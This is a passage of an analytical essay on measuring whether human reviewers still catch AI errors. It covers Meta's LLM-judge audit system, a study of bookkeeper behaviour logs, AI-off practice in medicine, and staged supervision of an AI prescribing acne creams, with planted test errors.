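Using the overlap between two reviewers to estimate their catch rates works only if an error that one misses is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. In practice, both tend to miss the hard ones. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 30%. Each reviewer's true catch rate is 60%. They both catch the same 45% of errors, which is three-quarters of what either one catches, so the estimate is 75%. Second reviews are still useful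 for finding errors, but testing reviewers on known errors measures their catch rate more accurately.

### A deployed system at Meta

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, September 2026) describes how Meta combines several of these methods. The company runs AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. For each sampled conversation, a human reviewer and an AI judge decide separately whether the agent did its job. If they agree, that verdict is final. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both verdicts and the AI judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them.

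The company then adds the audited cases to a reference set, which it keeps renewing. It uses this set to test reviewers every two weeks and slips test items into their normal queue without telling them. The tests led to more than 70 reviewer reassignments. The company tests new versions of the AI judge on a separate set that does not change.

The weak point is that nobody rechecks cases where the AI and the first reviewer make the same mistake. If the AI misses 30% of failures and the reviewer misses 40%, both miss 12% when their misses are independent, and up to 30% when they tend to miss the same cases. Only the unannounced test items would show how much their misses overlap.

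Luo and Gao measure accuracy as the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who guesses. They prefer this to agreement, which can fall when reviewers start to find real failures. Their own AI judge shows why such a measure is necessary. After more than a year of use, its components all looked acceptable and the human reviewers working with it had been compensating for its errors, but in the first audit it scored −0.022 on detecting failures of the agent's ability.

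A fall in the score shows that something is wrong but not what, which limits the score's use for studying drift. For the reviewer in the first section, it falls from 0.70 to 0.54 if her standard moves, to 0.46 if she loses sensitivity, and to 0.49 if she stops reading three outputs in ten. To identify the cause, we need the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

Knowing both rates also makes it possible to correct the figures for the AI. If $p$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $H$ the catch rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the reviewer flags a share of

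$$y = F + (H - F)\,p.$$

After her standard has moved, the reviewer in the first section has $H = 0.56$ and $F = 0.024$, and she flags 4.8% of outputs. Solving for $p$ gives 4.5%, the true error rate. Using her rates from the year before, 0.80 and 0.10, would give minus 7%. An impossible number is a good sign that the reviewer has changed, but a smaller drift would produce a wrong number that looked plausible.

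Over four and a half months, the human reviewers' scores at Meta rose by 0.11 to 0.16 on the four things the company measured, and the AI judge's scores rose too. Luo and Gao can't say why, because the guidelines, training and audit samples all changed during that time. Both sets of scores then levelled off for ten weeks. After that, the reviewers' verdicts always matched the audit. Luo and Gao are surely right to treat this as a failure of the measurement rather than as perfection. One possible cause is that the auditors had come to rely on the verdicts they were supposed to check, so an audit should include known errors to test whether the auditors catch them.

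### Whether behaviour logs could replace known answers

All these methods take effort, but software already records how long reviewers take and how often they change their minds. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) tested in November whether such records can identify good reviewers. They analysed 541,621 decisions by 483 bookkeepers who checked an AI's classification of financial transactions. The bookkeepers accepted the AI's answer 71% of the time.

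The researchers combined review time, self-correction and consistency into a score for expertise. They then checked, separately for each client a bookkeeper worked for, whether another reviewer later overturned the bookkeeper's corrections. They compared two groups among the bookkeepers who rarely revised their own decisions.

| Group | Bookkeeper–client pairs | Behaviour score | Corrections that survived |
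|---|---|---|---|
| At least 85% of corrections survived | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| Fewer than 85% survived | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

The behaviour score was higher for the group whose corrections nearly all failed. A fast, steady reviewer may be an expert or may not be thinking, and the log looks the same in either case.

The contrast in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used survival to form the groups. The second group must also have had too few corrections for their survival rates to reveal much about anyone. At least 98.5% of corrections survived at every level of experience. If those figures cover all the roughly 157,000 corrections, reviewers overturned at most about 2,400 of them, or around four for each pair in the second group.

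Survival is also a poor substitute for a catch rate because it covers only the changes a bookkeeper made. Someone who accepted every AI error would have no corrections to overturn. A correction also survives if nobody looks at it again. Sinha and Pandey found no change in survival from a bookkeeper's first week to beyond the sixteenth, and concluded that quality is a stable trait. But bookkeepers could have accepted more and more of the AI's errors over those weeks without affecting the figure.

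The main conclusion still holds, since a score that ranks people in the wrong order is useless no matter how small the groups are. A sudden drop in reading time is a good reason to test a reviewer, but logs can't replace the test.

### Working without the AI

The usual proposal for preventing deskilling is scheduled work without AI. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommend periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent reasoning. They don't say how much practice is enough or test whether it works.

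Detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, takes about 825 unaided colonoscopies in each period. A department that does 5,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 5% of them would need more than three years to reach that number. If the AI raises detection by a fifth, switching it off would also mean that doctors find no adenoma in about 14 patients a year in whom they would have found one with it.

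Testing doctors on stored material poses no risk to patients. A radiologist can read old mammograms with the AI off, and an endoscopist can mark the polyps in recorded procedures, although a recording doesn't test how well she exposes the bowel wall. Each case can have a known answer, so a few dozen provide more information than hundreds of live procedures. Live sessions without AI may still be worthwhile as practice or to prepare for outages. But their results will be hard to compare with earlier work if doctors choose easier patients for those days, so the sessions should be scheduled in advance.

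Neither kind of test measures how well someone reviews AI outputs. A doctor can remain excellent at reading mammograms on her own and still accept whatever the AI marks. To detect that, the hospital has to show her AI outputs that are wrong.

### What hospitals do now

Lenharo cites a 2026 survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned against depending on clinicians' watchfulness. Sri Adusumalli, Penn Medicine's chief health information officer, told a panel that "we humans are terrible at vigilance" and that relying on people as the safeguard is unsustainable (Becker's Health IT, May 2026).

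The responses mostly concern tools, training and outcomes. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before trainees use it. That may keep bad tools away from trainees, but a good tool can also weaken a reviewer, perhaps more easily. Tanner reports that Eric Poon at Duke Health was still asking in November which skills clinicians need to retain.

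A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in April comes closer to checking doctors' decisions. It proposes that hospital physicians meet weekly, fortnightly or monthly to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. Such meetings could uncover errors that an individual doctor missed. But they would start from outcomes, and many AI errors that doctors accept cause no visible harm, or cause it only years later, as with interval cancers. As AI spreads, there would also be too many patients to discuss.

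### Supervision that thins out in stages

A health authority might instead start with full supervision of an AI and relax it step by step. For example, a state might let an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician would review the AI's decisions after it made them. After that, physicians would check a weekly sample.

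This is a sensible way to introduce a low-risk system, and it is better than a permanent promise that a doctor will check everything. But it relies on the physicians' judgment to test the AI, and none of the three stages tests that judgment. If the physicians approve all of the first 100 prescriptions, the AI may be very good, or they may have approved them too easily.

If physicians reject none of 100 AI prescriptions, the state can be 95% confident that they would reject fewer than 3% of the AI's prescriptions overall. The AI's error rate is also below that limit if physicians catch every error. But it could be almost 5% if they catch 60% of errors, and almost 9% if they catch a third, as in Biro's simulation.

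The later stages make drift more likely and harder to detect. By the 500th patient, a physician may have seen hundreds of acceptable prescriptions. Objecting is also harder by then, since the patient may already be using the treatment. The sample will also contain few errors. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and 2% are wrong, they will see one error every two and a half weeks on average and need nearly four years to see 81.

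One advantage of reviewing decisions afterwards is that the state could add planted errors to the sample without risk to patients. An invented case, such as a prescription for someone who reported an allergy to the ingredient, would go to the reviewing physician but never to a pharmacy. Two planted cases a week would provide 81 known errors in about nine months, shared among all the reviewing physicians. For a few cases, a physician could also choose a treatment based on the patient's answers before seeing the AI's choice. Acne has several reasonable treatments, so a different choice would not count as an error, but comparing the choices would show whether the physicians still reach their own conclusions.
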